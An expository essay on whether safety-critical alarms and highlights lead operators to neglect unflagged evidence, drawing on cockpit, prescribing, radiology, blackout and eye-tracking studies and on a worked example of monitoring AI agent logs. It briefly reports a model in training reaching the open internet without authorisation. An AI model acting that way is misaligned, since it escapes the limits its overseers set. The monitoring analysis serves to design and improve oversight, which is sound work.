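# Whether flagging some monitoring signals as safety-critical leads operators to neglect other evidence

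## What a safety-critical flag is and what would count as neglect

People who monitor aircraft, chemical plants, patients and, lately, AI systems have more information than they can read. Designers of monitoring systems therefore mark a small part of it with flags, which are alarms, highlights or labels that give a signal priority. Examples include a red light beside a gauge, a box around one patch of an X-ray, and a warning on one log among thousands. A flag is safety-critical when it gives a signal priority because of possible harm. The operator is the person who watches the system and decides whether to act, such as a pilot, plant controller, radiologist or log reviewer. Operators can usually still consult the unflagged evidence, which stays on the screen or in the file.

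The worry is that operators will neglect evidence that isn't flagged. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of a radar screen on which a computer highlights targets. Even an experienced operator may overlook a target the computer leaves unmarked, though they would have spotted it on a screen without highlighting. Whether this happens, and whether it matters, depends on what we measure and what we compare it with.

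### From raw evidence to a decision

A flagging system starts with raw evidence, such as sensor readings or images. A rule or model turns the evidence into a score, and the system raises a flag if the score crosses a threshold. A display then shows the flag to an operator, who can still see the raw evidence. Designers have most of their freedom in choosing the threshold. If they lower it, the system catches more real events but also raises more false alarms.

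In a chemical plant, the raw evidence is a stream of temperatures and pressures. The rule compares each reading with a limit, so the reading itself serves as the score. When the pressure in a tank passes the limit, a tone sounds and a light turns red. Stanton and Baber write in *Comparing Verbal Media for alarm Handling* that alarms inform operators that some parameter has gone outside its tolerance. The operator can still call up the pressure curve for the past hour or look at the neighbouring tank. *Maximizing the Reliability of Operator Response to Alarms*, a guide to the industry's alarm standards by the consultancy exida, recommends that plants rank their alarms to show operators which are most critical.

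In breast screening, a radiologist examines X-ray images (mammograms) and decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. Detection software scores regions of the same images and places prompts on the suspicious ones. Alberdi and colleagues stress that a prompt shows the radiologist where to look and does not give a diagnosis. The radiologist has to judge each marked region and can still see the whole image.

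Warnings on the logs of AI agents are more recent. An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, running commands and using other software, and its log records what it did. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* outlines a system that OpenAI described on October 29, 2026. For most activity, light classifiers first screen signals read from inside the model. OpenAI set this screen to catch as much as possible and accepted that it would raise false alarms. A second AI model then reviews the agent's reasoning and actions, and an investigating agent reconstructs the suspicious cases before people get involved. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when a model in training reached the open internet in September, the system flagged the incident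 within 15 minutes and a human responder began to review the alert three minutes later.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, treat the overseer's job as a signal detection task in which overseers look for cues and accumulate evidence until it warrants stepping in. The cues have to be available, and the overseer has to notice them and interpret them correctly. A flag mainly helps with noticing. Neglect here means failing to notice or weigh evidence that is available. An operator who has only the alarm to go on therefore has no other evidence to neglect. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, give the example of a remote smoke detector, whose alarm the person at the desk cannot check against anything else.

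### Two errors and two habits

A wrong or missing flag can lead an operator to make two kinds of mistake. Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA, calls it an omission error when people fail to notice a problem because the automated aid failed to detect it. For example, a radiologist might miss a visible tumour because it carries no prompt. A commission error happens when people follow a wrong flag without checking it or despite contradictory evidence. For example, a plant operator might shut down a pump because of a faulty alarm, even though three working gauges show normal flow.

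An operator makes an omission error by overlooking an event that nothing has flagged, and a commission error by overlooking or discounting unflagged evidence about an event that the system has flagged wrongly.

The errors come from two habits that are often sound. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, define compliance as the tendency to take the action an alert cues, and reliance as the tendency not to act while there is no alert. People comply with a fire alarm when they leave the building because it rings, and rely on it when they sleep soundly because it is silent. Where other evidence is available, operators can also cross-check a flag before responding to it, or inspect the raw evidence when there is no flag. According to Alberdi and colleagues, undue compliance produces commission errors and undue reliance produces omission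 errors.

Automation bias is a tendency to use a system's output instead of searching for and weighing evidence oneself. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental work, attributes errors of both omission and commission to it when the aid is imperfect. But an operator can miss an unflagged event without this bias. Alberdi and colleagues point out that even a radiologist who distrusts the software spends time and concentration sorting through false prompts, which leaves less of both for the rest of the image.

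### Ten thousand agent runs

In a hypothetical example, a company logs 10,000 runs of an AI agent, 100 of which are harmful. Its monitor has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it flags 90 of the harmful runs and misses the other 10. Its false-alarm rate is 5%, so it also flags 495 of the 9,900 harmless runs. In total, reviewers have 585 flagged runs to check.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
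| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Unflagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Reviewers do not see the table by columns. They see a flag, or no flag, and want to know how likely harm is in each case. The positive predictive value is the share of flags that mark a real event, and the negative predictive value is the share of unflagged cases that contain none:

$$\text{PPV}=\frac{90}{585}=15.4\%\qquad \text{NPV}=\frac{9{,}405}{9{,}415}=99.89\%$$

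The monitor flags nine in ten harmful runs, and about one in six or seven flagged runs is harmful. Among unflagged runs, one in 942 is harmful, so a flagged run is about 145 times as likely to be harmful as an unflagged one.

Both predictive values depend on how common harm is as well as on the monitor. With sensitivity *s*, false-alarm rate *f* and a share *b* of harmful runs, the positive predictive value is

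$$\text{PPV}=\frac{s\,b}{s\,b+f\,(1-b)}$$

If only 10 of the 10,000 runs were harmful, the same monitor would raise about 509 flags, of which 9 (1.8%) would be right. The unflagged runs would be even safer, with one harmful run in about 9,500. Manzey and colleagues used this effect in their experiments, changing how often critical events occurred to produce alarms with positive predictive values from 0.1 to 0.9. The negative predictive value moved the other way, between 0.98 and 0.41. They also suggest that operators learn the predictive values from experience, but not the monitor's hit rate or false-alarm rate.

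The example also shows why operators flag runs. At five minutes a run, one reviewer would need 833 hours, or about 21 forty-hour weeks, to read everything, and 99% of that reading would turn up nothing. Reading only the 585 flagged runs would take 49 hours. Real volumes are far larger. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding runs over five months, and that about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them set off by the company's own deliberate tests.

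The ten unflagged harmful runs are hard to find by any method. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI sends a random 5% of the activity that passes its first screen to further review. A check of that size would cover 471 of the 9,415 unflagged runs here. It would include an average of 0.5 harmful runs, and about 60% of the time it would include none.

### The same events, with and without flags

An omission error is a miss that happens *because* no flag appeared, and nobody can read that "because" off a single miss. People overlook things on plain displays too. The causal claim therefore needs a comparison. Take the events that the system fails to flag: do operators miss these same events more often when flags are present than when there are none? In symbols, with *U* for the set of unflagged events, the neglect that the flags cause is

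$$N=P(\text{miss}\mid U,\ \text{flags present})-P(\text{miss}\mid U,\ \text{no flags})$$

and the claim is that *N* is greater than zero.

To estimate *N*, an experimenter randomly assigns people to two groups, gives both the same raw evidence and the same amount of time, and shows the flags to only one group. The experimenter already knows which events the system leaves unflagged and can count how many of them each group misses. Skitka used this design in a simulated cockpit.

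Comparing flagged with unflagged events within a single group can mislead. Suppose that reviewers without flags skim all 10,000 runs and catch 70% of the harmful ones of either kind. The next table compares this result with two hypothetical outcomes for reviewers who have flags.

| | Caught, of the 90 that the monitor flags | Caught, of the 10 that it does not | Total caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flags | 70% | 70% | 70 |
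| Flags, no neglect | 95% | 70% | 92.5 |
| Flags, neglect | 95% | 20% | 87.5 |

In the middle row, reviewers do 25 percentage points better on flagged runs than on unflagged ones because the flags make those runs easier, while results on the unflagged runs stay the same. Only the bottom row shows neglect, with results on unflagged runs falling to 20% from the 70% in the top row.

The shortcut is also flawed because the events a monitor catches tend to differ from those it misses. A crude attack that triggers a classifier, for example, may also be easier for a reviewer to notice. Reviewers without flags might find 75% of the events the monitor catches and 40% of those it misses, so there would be a gap before anyone switched the flags on. We can avoid this problem by comparing how often reviewers find the same unflagged events when other events are flagged and when none are.

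The test works less well for commission errors because, as Skitka notes, they are logically possible only when there is an aid to follow. A group without flags therefore has no matching errors to count. Experimenters instead have to find out whether people saw the contradicting evidence and how much weight they gave it.

### When looking less is the right choice

A positive *N* does not by itself show that the flags do harm. Suppose the reviewers have time for only 1,000 of the 10,000 runs and recognise every harmful run they open. Without flags, they pick runs at random and find on average 10 of the 100 harmful ones, including one of the ten that the monitor would have missed. With flags, they open all 585 flagged runs and 415 of the others, and find 90 flagged harmful runs and an average of 0.4 unflagged ones. Prioritising the flagged runs is sensible here because the reviewers catch nine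 times as many harmful runs overall, even though their chance of catching any given unflagged harmful run falls by more than half.

Neglect becomes harmful when the loss on unflagged events outweighs the gain on flagged ones. Let *u* be the share of harmful runs that reviewers catch without flags, *h* the share of flagged ones they catch with flags, and *l* the share of unflagged ones they catch with flags. The flags raise the total catch if

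$$s\,(h-u)>(1-s)\,(u-l)$$

The neglectful reviewers in the table above catch 70% of harmful runs without flags. With flags, they catch 95% of the flagged harmful runs and 20% of the unflagged ones, so flags increase the total caught only if the monitor's sensitivity exceeds two thirds. At 90% sensitivity, they catch 17.5 more per hundred harmful runs than without flags. At 50%, they catch 57.5 per hundred, down from 70. Even at 90%, neglect makes them miss five runs per hundred that they could in principle have caught.

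The inequality gives every miss equal weight, which Alberdi and colleagues warn against. If misses have worse consequences in the cases the tool handles badly, the total loss can rise while the number of misses falls. In the example, the flags would do net harm if an unflagged harmful run did more than four and a half times as much damage as a flagged one. Alberdi and colleagues also raise a concern about fairness, because a medical aid may lower the risk for the average patient but raise it for patients of a certain age or ethnic group. A good average then hides a transfer of risk from some people to others.

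How often an operator looks at the unflagged evidence doesn't settle whether they are neglecting it either. Looking takes attention from other tasks, so the right amount depends on what else needs attention. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* formalises this for a flight simulation in which one of several tasks is automated. The model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention and compares what participants did with the way that has the lowest penalty. In that simulation, the best pattern of looking was the same however reliable the automation was, so greater reliability did not justify looking less often.

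The standard also helps avoid blaming operators too quickly. Alberdi and colleagues report an objection by the human-factors researcher Moray that the word "complacency" blames the operator when the tool is often at fault. "Neglect" can imply the same thing. An operator who skips 9,000 harmless logs to read 585 doubtful ones may be doing the job well and still miss an important one.

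## What operators infer when nothing is flagged

When a monitoring system usually flags trouble, an operator who sees no flag has some reason to think that all is well, but may then stop looking for problems the system misses. The most direct test of this is a simulated-cockpit experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999. They compared people with and without a monitoring aid on events that the aid failed to announce.

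### Six events that the aid did not announce

Eighty undergraduates flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes each. Their main job was to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick. They also had to watch four gauges and a map, and press a button whenever a gauge went into the red or their aircraft passed a marked point. A red gauge returned to normal after ten seconds, so students who didn't look in time missed the event. Half the students also had an on-screen aid that announced events and recommended a response.

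The flights contained 100 events. The aid gave the right instruction on 88, made no announcement on six and gave a wrong instruction on six. Skitka told the students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and the map were always right.

On the six unannounced events, students with the aid missed 2.44 on average and students without it missed 0.18. Those are miss rates of 41% and 3%, so *N*, the extra share of unflagged events that people miss because of the flags, is about 38 percentage points. Skitka counted any response as noticing, even the wrong button, so a miss means that the student did nothing at all. (Her discussion puts the aided students' accuracy on these events at 65%, but 2.44 misses in six comes to 59%.)

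The students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Only one student followed none of them, and 23% followed all six. Yet the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.68 for those without it.

| Average correct responses | With the aid | Without the aid | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 events with a correct instruction | 83.03 | 71.85 | +11.18 |
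| 6 events with no announcement | 3.56 | 5.82 | −2.26 |
| 6 events with a wrong instruction | 2.08 | about 6 | about −3.9 |
| All 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 | +4.99 |

Skitka does not report the unaided students' score on the events with a wrong instruction. The "about 6" is their total minus the other two rows.

A correct instruction from the aid raised the chance of a correct response by about 13 percentage points, while a missing announcement lowered the chance of any response by 38, so one missing announcement cancelled the benefit of about three correct instructions. The students still did better with the aid because 88 of its instructions were correct and only 12 were missing or wrong. With a less accurate aid, they could have done worse than with none.

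In a questionnaire, the students estimated on average that the aid was 81% reliable in announcing events, when it was actually 94% reliable. This suggests that they did not trust it blindly, yet they still missed two in five of the events it failed to announce.

Students who said the aid made them more accurate, or let them off-load responsibility, tended to miss more of the unannounced events (a correlation of 0.44 for each belief). Students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions tended to miss fewer (−0.35). Skitka writes that students who considered the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, but the negative correlation in her table indicates the opposite. These figures come from 39 people who answered after the flights, so their performance may have shaped their opinions.

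### Prescriptions without a warning

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, tested the same idea with a task closer to professional work than pressing buttons for coloured gauges. They had 120 medical students in the last two years of their degree use simulated hospital software to prescribe listed medicines for nine hypothetical patients. Each list contained one medicine that was dangerous for that patient, for instance because it interacted with another drug. A pharmacist rated one of the nine errors as potentially lethal, five as serious and three as significant.

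For three of the patients, the software warned the student about the dangerous medicine. For another three, it did not warn about the dangerous medicine but gave a false alert about a safe one. For the remaining three there were no alerts, and the students knew that nothing was checking their work. Every student worked under all three conditions, and the researchers randomised which patients came with each. A drug reference inside the software had the information needed to find every error. The researchers told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always check the reference.

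| | Dangerous prescriptions missed |
|---|---|
| No alerts | 49.1% |
| Correct alert | 8.3% |
| No alert for the error, false alert elsewhere | 77.8% |

Faulty alerts raised the miss rate by 28.7 percentage points compared with having no alerts. Students also withheld the safe medicine in 64.3% of the cases with a false alert. Neither interruptions nor lengthening the list from three medicines to eight made a measurable difference to either kind of error.

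Without help, the students in the cockpit rarely missed the unannounced events, but the medical students missed half the errors, so alerts could help the medical students much more. A correct alert cut their miss rate by 41 percentage points. On these figures, the software would reduce the number of missed errors if it flagged more than about 41% of all errors. The same calculation for Skitka's cockpit experiment gives about 75%. Both calculations leave out the harm from wrong flags and assume that people would behave the same way with a better or worse system. Even so, they illustrate that people have less to lose by relying on flags when they would notice less on their own.

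Whenever the software in the prescribing experiment missed an error, it also raised a false alert about another medicine for the same patient. A student may have dealt with that alert and felt that the software had found the problem. The 28.7 points therefore mix the effects of a missing alert and a misleading one, a problem Skitka's experiment doesn't have.

The experiment also recorded when students opened the drug reference. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019) analysed these logs, leaving out the interrupted cases. Where students opened the reference, they spent 34% of their time reading it without alerts, 18.2% with correct alerts and 26.6% with faulty ones. Some of this drop is harmless, since a correct alert already identifies the error. But when the software missed the error, fewer students opened the entry on the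 dangerous medicine than when there were no alerts. Those who didn't open it were more likely to miss the error.

Without alerts, 35% of students missed the error despite opening the entry that would have revealed it, and with faulty alerts 46% did. Alerts may therefore affect how carefully people read as well as whether they look. The researchers randomised the alerts, so we can attribute the drop in checking to the alerts. Time pressure can't explain the drop, because the students had no time limit and no competing task. The evidence that less checking led to more errors is weaker, because students who knew less about medicines may also have checked less.

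### Why checking less can be rational

In the example of 10,000 AI agent runs, 1% are harmful. A reviewer who learns that the monitor has not flagged a run should lower that estimate, because the monitor flags most harmful runs. With sensitivity *s*, false-alarm rate *f* and a share *b* of harmful runs, the odds of harm in an unflagged run are

$$\frac{b}{1-b}\times\frac{1-s}{1-f}$$

For the monitor in the example, the second fraction is 0.10/0.95, so the absence of a flag cuts the odds that a run is harmful to about a tenth of what they were. A reviewer can learn more from the absence of a flag when the monitor is better. If the sensitivity rose from 90% to 99%, only one unflagged run in about 9,400 would be harmful, compared with one in 942.

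The difference in working time is large. Suppose that reading a run takes five minutes and that reviewers notice 70% of the harmful runs they read without a flag. Without a monitor, they spend about 12 hours for each harmful run they catch. If they read the flagged runs and recognise 95% of the harmful ones, they spend 34 minutes per catch. Reading the unflagged runs takes 112 hours per catch, or nearly three working weeks.

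Alberdi and colleagues call this *normative reliance*. Operators learn from experience that there is usually no target when there is no prompt, so they search less. They then miss some targets they would have found unaided, without any lapse of reasoning or discipline. Alberdi and colleagues add that operators are especially likely to do this when they can't examine everything in detail anyway.

This argument justifies reviewing fewer unflagged cases, but not dismissing the evidence found in them. For example, a reviewer might open an unflagged log and see the agent sending passwords to an outside address. If this happens in half of harmful runs and in one harmless run in a thousand, whether or not the monitor flags them, then seeing it multiplies the odds of harm by 500 and raises the probability from about 0.1% to 35%. That is more than twice the 15.4% for an average flagged run, so a reviewer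 who lets it pass because there was no flag has weighed the evidence wrongly.

In Skitka's experiment the gauges were always right, so a student who saw a red gauge had no reason to doubt it when the aid announced nothing. Missing a red gauge was defensible only if the student was spending that attention on something else. But students with the aid tracked the target no better than those without it, and rated the task no easier. Relying on the aid did make their responses to announced events quicker or surer, and that may be all they wanted from it.

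### Three routes to a missed event

From their work on breast-screening software and from earlier research, Alberdi and colleagues describe three routes by which prompts could make people miss more.

With **reduced search**, the radiologist misses a tumour because they stop before properly examining the whole image. They may have learned that areas without prompts are usually healthy, or run out of time after working through false prompts.

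With a **raised threshold**, the radiologist sees the suspicious mark but wants stronger evidence before acting on it. Working alone, they would have recalled the woman for further tests to be safe, but with the software they wait for a prompt and let the case go when none appears. This too can be reasonable. Suppose a clinic can retest only 40 women in every thousand, and prompts lead its radiologists to recall ten women they would otherwise have sent home. To stay within 40, they have to drop ten others, who would naturally be borderline cases with no prompt. The clinic may find more cancers overall but still miss some that it used to find.

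The remaining route is **diagnostic misuse**, in which the radiologist gives the prompts, or their absence, more weight than the designers intended. Under the procedure, radiologists who had already decided on a recall were not to change their minds after seeing the prompts. A radiologist who cancels a recall because the software marked nothing has broken this rule and could in principle notice. A raised threshold is harder to catch because the radiologist may not realise it has shifted.

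A record of what people looked at can reveal neglect from reduced search, but it can miss neglect from a raised threshold, because a radiologist whose threshold has risen may still have examined every part of the image. In the prescribing experiment, the students who never opened the relevant entry fit reduced search. The logs don't show whether those who opened it and still missed the error read it carelessly or saw the warning and judged it too weak to act on.

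Much of the literature would call all of this complacency, which usually means that people are content and don't look for problems because they don't expect any. Alberdi and colleagues argue that this explanation is often wrong. In their breast-screening study, the software affected radiologists' decisions even when the radiologists said they mistrusted it. They also cite Wickens and Dixon, who proposed that busy operators know an aid is unreliable but depend on it to save their attention for other tasks. Skitka's students underestimated their aid and still missed events, which is further evidence that low trust doesn't prevent omissions.

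But complacency does explain some cases. Alberdi and colleagues list handing over responsibility to the tool among the causes, and compare it to people making less effort when they work in a group. The correlation between off-loading responsibility and missed events in the cockpit fits this account. So does an earlier analysis that Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera report, in which the medical students who missed errors had a lower mental load than those who caught them. If the alerts had overloaded the students, we would expect those who missed errors to have the higher load.

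Operators can miss unflagged events for reasons other than complacency. A hospital that assumes complacency may lecture its radiologists about vigilance when their real problem is a fixed number of recall appointments.

### What the lost catches cost

In an extreme case, reviewers with flags would find none of the unflagged harmful runs among the 10,000. They would still catch 95% of the 90 flagged harmful runs, or 85.5, while reviewers without flags would catch 70% of all 100 harmful runs, or 70.

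The total rises by 15.5, but this is the difference between a larger gain and a loss. Among the 90 runs that the monitor can flag, the catch goes up from 63 to 85.5, a gain of 22.5. Among the ten that it misses, the catch falls from seven to zero. The flags therefore do net harm if an unflagged harmful run costs more than 22.5/7, or about 3.2, times as much as a flagged one. In general, the break-even ratio is the gain on flagged runs divided by the loss on unflagged ones, which are the two sides of the inequality in the previous section:

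$$k=\frac{s\,(h-u)}{(1-s)\,(u-l)}$$

The result depends heavily on the monitor's sensitivity:

| Sensitivity | Harmful runs caught with flags, of 100 | Catches lost among unflagged runs | Break-even cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5 | 35 | 0.36 |
| 70% | 66.5 | 21 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 76 | 14 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 85.5 | 7 | 3.2 |
| 99% | 94.1 | 0.7 | 35 |

If the ratio is below 1, the flags do harm even if all harmful runs are equally bad. Under these assumptions, the ratio is below 1 when the sensitivity is below about 74%.

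The ratio of 3.2 assumes that the harmful runs the monitor misses are no harder for a person to notice than the ones it flags. If reviewers without flags would catch 75% of the harmful runs that the monitor flags but only 40% of those it misses, neglecting the missed runs does less harm, and the ratio rises to 4.5. The calculation also leaves out the effect of false alarms and assumes that reviewers neglect the unflagged runs completely.

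The largest assumption is that, without flags, somebody would read all 10,000 runs. If reviewers without flags had time for only 1,000 runs chosen at random, they would catch an average of seven harmful runs, including 0.7 that the monitor misses. The flags would then be worth having unless an unflagged harmful run did more than about 113 times as much harm as a flagged one. A company that could read only a small share of its logs therefore loses very little when its reviewers ignore the unflagged ones. A hospital could lose much more if a radiologist would otherwise have examined every image.

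An average over all operators can also be misleading. Earlier studies had found that, on average, the breast-screening software either helped or made no difference. Alberdi and colleagues found that it reduced errors by some radiologists on some cases and increased them for others.

### When the alarms themselves have stopped

These calculations all assume that the monitor is running. A crashed monitor also raises no flags, so an operator who takes the absence of flags as a good sign may not notice the crash.

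In principle, operators could work out whether a lack of flags means that the monitor has failed. The monitor in the example flags about six runs in every 100, most of them harmless. If it is working, the chance of seeing no flags in 100 runs is only 0.24%. If it is out of order one time in a thousand, the probability that it has failed is about 29% after 100 runs without a flag, and over 99% after 200. False alarms are a nuisance, but they do show that the monitor is working, so a long enough gap between flags should make an operator more worried.

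On 14 August 2003, operators at FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, did not draw this conclusion. That afternoon, a blackout hit an area of the United States and Canada where about 50 million people lived. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) reconstructs what happened in the control room.

FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled shortly after 14:14, and the company had no alarm for a failure of the alarm system. The rest of the control system generally kept collecting correct live measurements. Operators could have followed the state of the network by checking many separate screens by hand, but they did not know that they needed to. This would also have been slow during two short periods that afternoon, when both of the servers involved were down and a screen could take up to 59 seconds to refresh.

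People outside the control room could see that something was wrong. At 14:27 a high-voltage line that FirstEnergy shared with a neighbouring company, AEP, briefly disconnected. AEP called five minutes later to ask about it, and FirstEnergy's operators said they had seen nothing. At 15:19 AEP called again with confirmation from the site. The FirstEnergy operator replied that they had received no alarms and so saw no problem. By then another major line had touched a tree and failed, and no one in the control room knew.

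AEP's call showed that a line had disconnected and that an alarm at FirstEnergy had failed to go off. The operators could have questioned their alarms, but they doubted the call because no alarm had gone off.

A second line failed at 15:32, and power plants and other control centres began to call about voltage spikes and fault recorders that had triggered. One operator suggested that it was "somebody else's problem" and added, "I'm not showing anything." A third line failed for good at 15:41. A minute later, an operator told the company's computer staff that nothing seemed to be updating.

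The computer staff had known of trouble for much longer, because automatic messages had alerted them to failing terminals and servers from 14:20. At 15:08 they restarted the main server. Its start-up checks showed everything running, so they believed they had fixed it. The alarms were still frozen, but the staff did not ask the operators whether they were working. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report by the body that oversees the reliability of the North American grid, says that more than 90 minutes passed before the operators began to suspect the alarm software.

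We can't measure how much the alarm system increased neglect from a single accident, because there was no control room without alarms to compare. Operators who had never had alarms might have watched the screens more closely, or the amount of data might have overwhelmed them. But in the 15:19 call, an experienced operator did conclude aloud from the absence of an alarm that there was no problem.

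That inference was only one cause of the blackout. The task force also blames overgrown trees, FirstEnergy's poor understanding of its own network and weak diagnostic support from the regional coordinator. Its simulations suggest that better-informed operators could have changed the outcome. Cutting 500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 15:41 might not have saved the third line, which was already touching a tree, but it would have kept the next major line, Sammis–Star, in service. That line failed just before 16:06, and the blackout spread across the region within minutes.

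## How a highlight draws attention away from the rest of a display

FirstEnergy's operators missed the failing lines because no alarm sounded. An operator can also miss unflagged evidence because a flag has appeared somewhere else. For example, a pilot studying a flashing warning may not notice another gauge moving into the red. Psychologists call it attentional tunnelling when a person focuses on one source for so long that they miss important events elsewhere.

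### What decides where an operator looks

The psychologist Christopher Wickens proposed that four things decide where an operator looks, and their initials give his SEEV model its name. *Salience* is how strongly something stands out. *Effort* is the work of moving the eyes, head or mouse to it. *Expectancy* is how likely the operator thinks it is that there will be something new to see there. *Value* is how much it matters to know. In its additive form, the model scores each area of a display as

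$$P(A)=s\,S-ef\,Ef+ex\,Ex+v\,V$$

Here *P(A)* is the tendency to look at area *A*, the capitalised terms are the four influences, and the lowercase letters are weights that researchers choose for the task. Effort has a minus sign because people look less often at things that are hard to reach.

In a chemical plant, an operator often looks at a pressure reading that changes every minute and sits in the middle of the screen, because the operator expects it to have changed (high expectancy) and can see it easily (low effort). The same operator may rarely check the state of a relief valve if it hardly ever changes and is two menus away, even though a stuck valve could destroy the plant.

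A critical label can change all four terms in an item's favour. A bright colour raises the item's salience. The label raises expectancy if earlier flags usually marked real events. The word "critical" raises the item's value, and a box or an arrow reduces the effort of finding it.

Unflagged items lose attention even if nothing about them changes, because people can look at only so much at once. Suppose that four gauges are equally noticeable, each with a score of 1, and each gets a quarter of the operator's glances. If a red light raises one gauge's score to 3, and glances are divided in proportion to the scores, that gauge gets half of them and the others get a sixth each, a third less than before.

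Drawing attention away from the rest of a display may be justified. Operators have good reason to look at what is likely or important, and a bright colour is useful only if it points them to it. A flag therefore causes unnecessary neglect of other signals when it attracts more attention, or holds it for longer, than the event deserves.

### Four drones and 32 icons

Wu and Feit (2025), in *Understanding and Predicting Temporal Visual Attention Influenced by Dynamic Highlights*, measured this shift of attention with an eye tracker. Twenty-eight people at Saarland University, most of whom had never flown a drone, monitored four simulated drones. Each drone had eight icons with values such as battery level, wind speed and altitude. Four of these values could become critical, for instance when the battery fell below 10%, and participants pressed the space bar when they noticed a critical value.

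Each participant completed four five-minute sessions, divided into 15-second intervals. In 64 of the 80 intervals, one icon became critical and stayed critical until the interval ended. In 33 of those 64, the icon also got a yellow background. The researchers interrupted the task 20 times to ask about the values of two icons. This tested situation awareness, an operator's current knowledge of the state of the whole system.

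| | With highlight | Without highlight |
|---|---|---|
| Critical situations detected | 96.2% | 74.8% |
| Average response time | 1.33 s | 5.16 s |
| Looks at an icon that a question was about | 1.27 | 2.62 |
| Return visits to that icon | 0.11 | 0.70 |
| Moves between icons, per second | 2.54 | 3.08 |
| Situation-awareness score | 0.49 | 0.51 |

In Wu and Feit's study, participants missed one in 26 highlighted events but one in four plain ones. This is good evidence that highlights help people notice the events they mark, but it doesn't prove that highlights made people worse at noticing the others. The study mixed highlighted and plain events in the same sessions, and nobody worked entirely without highlights, so we can't calculate how much neglect the highlights caused.

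The display also never showed more than one critical icon at a time, so a highlighted event did not compete directly with a plain one. If highlights lowered detection of the plain events, it was most likely because participants had learned to wait for the yellow highlight.

Wu and Feit used eye-tracking data to calculate each icon's share of the attention that all 32 icons received. If people looked around at random, each icon would get about 3%. A highlighted icon's share rose to about 50% within a second, while a critical icon without a highlight only reached about 10%. The other 31 icons therefore averaged 1.6% each with the highlight and 2.9% without it.

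This narrowing was brief. The highlighted icon's share began to fall within a second of the event and was close to that of a plain critical icon after five seconds. Even if each of the 33 highlights had narrowed attention for a full five seconds, the total would be only 14% of the 20 minutes. A short distraction matters little if the other event stays visible for 15 seconds, but an operator could miss an event that lasts two seconds.

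When another icon was highlighted, participants also looked only half as often at the icons they were asked about. This is partly because people who haven't yet found a critical event keep searching and see other icons along the way, while a highlight ends that search early. Participants then had almost four extra seconds to look around, but they explored less over the interval as a whole.

The interruptions for questions came at the same moments for everyone, which weakens the comparison. Five of the 20 fell during highlighted events and 13 during plain ones. If the ten icons in the first group happened to be less interesting, people would have looked at them less anyway.

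The participants with less exposure to these icons also didn't know much less about them. The situation-awareness scores were nearly equal, and the small difference was not statistically significant. The test had only ten questions during highlighted events, so it could easily have missed a modest loss of awareness. The scores may also have been similar because participants barely read the icons in either case, spending an average of 0.10 seconds on them with a highlight and 0.19 seconds without one.

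Wu and Feit also trained a model to predict how a critical icon's share of attention changes over time. For highlighted icons, its average error was about 0.05, compared with 0.11 for the best of the three existing models they tested. Designers could use such a model to estimate how long a highlight will hold people's attention, although the researchers have tested it only on yellow highlights in this one interface.

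### An important target without an arrow

Researchers need to show a flag and another item at the same time to test whether the flag makes people miss the other item. Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998), in *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, did this with a simulated helmet display, which lays symbols over the wearer's view of the outside world. Eight Army personnel and eight civilians searched for tanks, soldiers and land mines in hilly terrain projected on the walls of a room. For half of these targets, an arrow pointed towards the target and turned into a marker once the target was in view.

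In a tenth of the trials, the terrain also contained a nuclear device, which never had an arrow. The researchers told participants that reporting the device took priority over reporting anything else. The device also contrasted more strongly with the background than the other targets did.

The device always appeared with an ordinary target, which had an arrow in some trials and none in others. This let the researchers compare how often people found the unflagged device with and without an arrow on the other target. The arrows helped participants find the ordinary targets but drew their attention away from the device.

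Participants were also more likely to detect the ordinary targets than the device, even though they had been told the device was important. In terms of the SEEV model, the device had higher value and salience than the ordinary targets, but these did not make up for its lower expectancy, which came from its rarity.

Two features of the design complicate the result. Participants could report only one object per trial, so anyone who followed the arrow and reported the tank could not then report the device. Some of the misses may therefore come from search order. Someone in the field could keep looking, though people often stop once they have found something. The design also used arrows to mark every tank but no soldiers. If tanks were easier to spot, people could have reported them before seeing the device even without the arrows. The land mines allow a fairer comparison because half of them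 had arrows.

Participants also found the device more often when the symbols moved with the terrain, keeping the marker on the target, than when the symbols stayed in a fixed place on the display. This may help because the wearer can read the marker without looking away from the terrain.

*Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) reviews later experiments by Yeh's group that used helmet displays. When the arrows in the helmet were right, they worked better than cues on a hand-held display, but when the arrows pointed to the wrong object, they did more harm. Cues in the helmet also made people less likely to detect important threats that had no cue.

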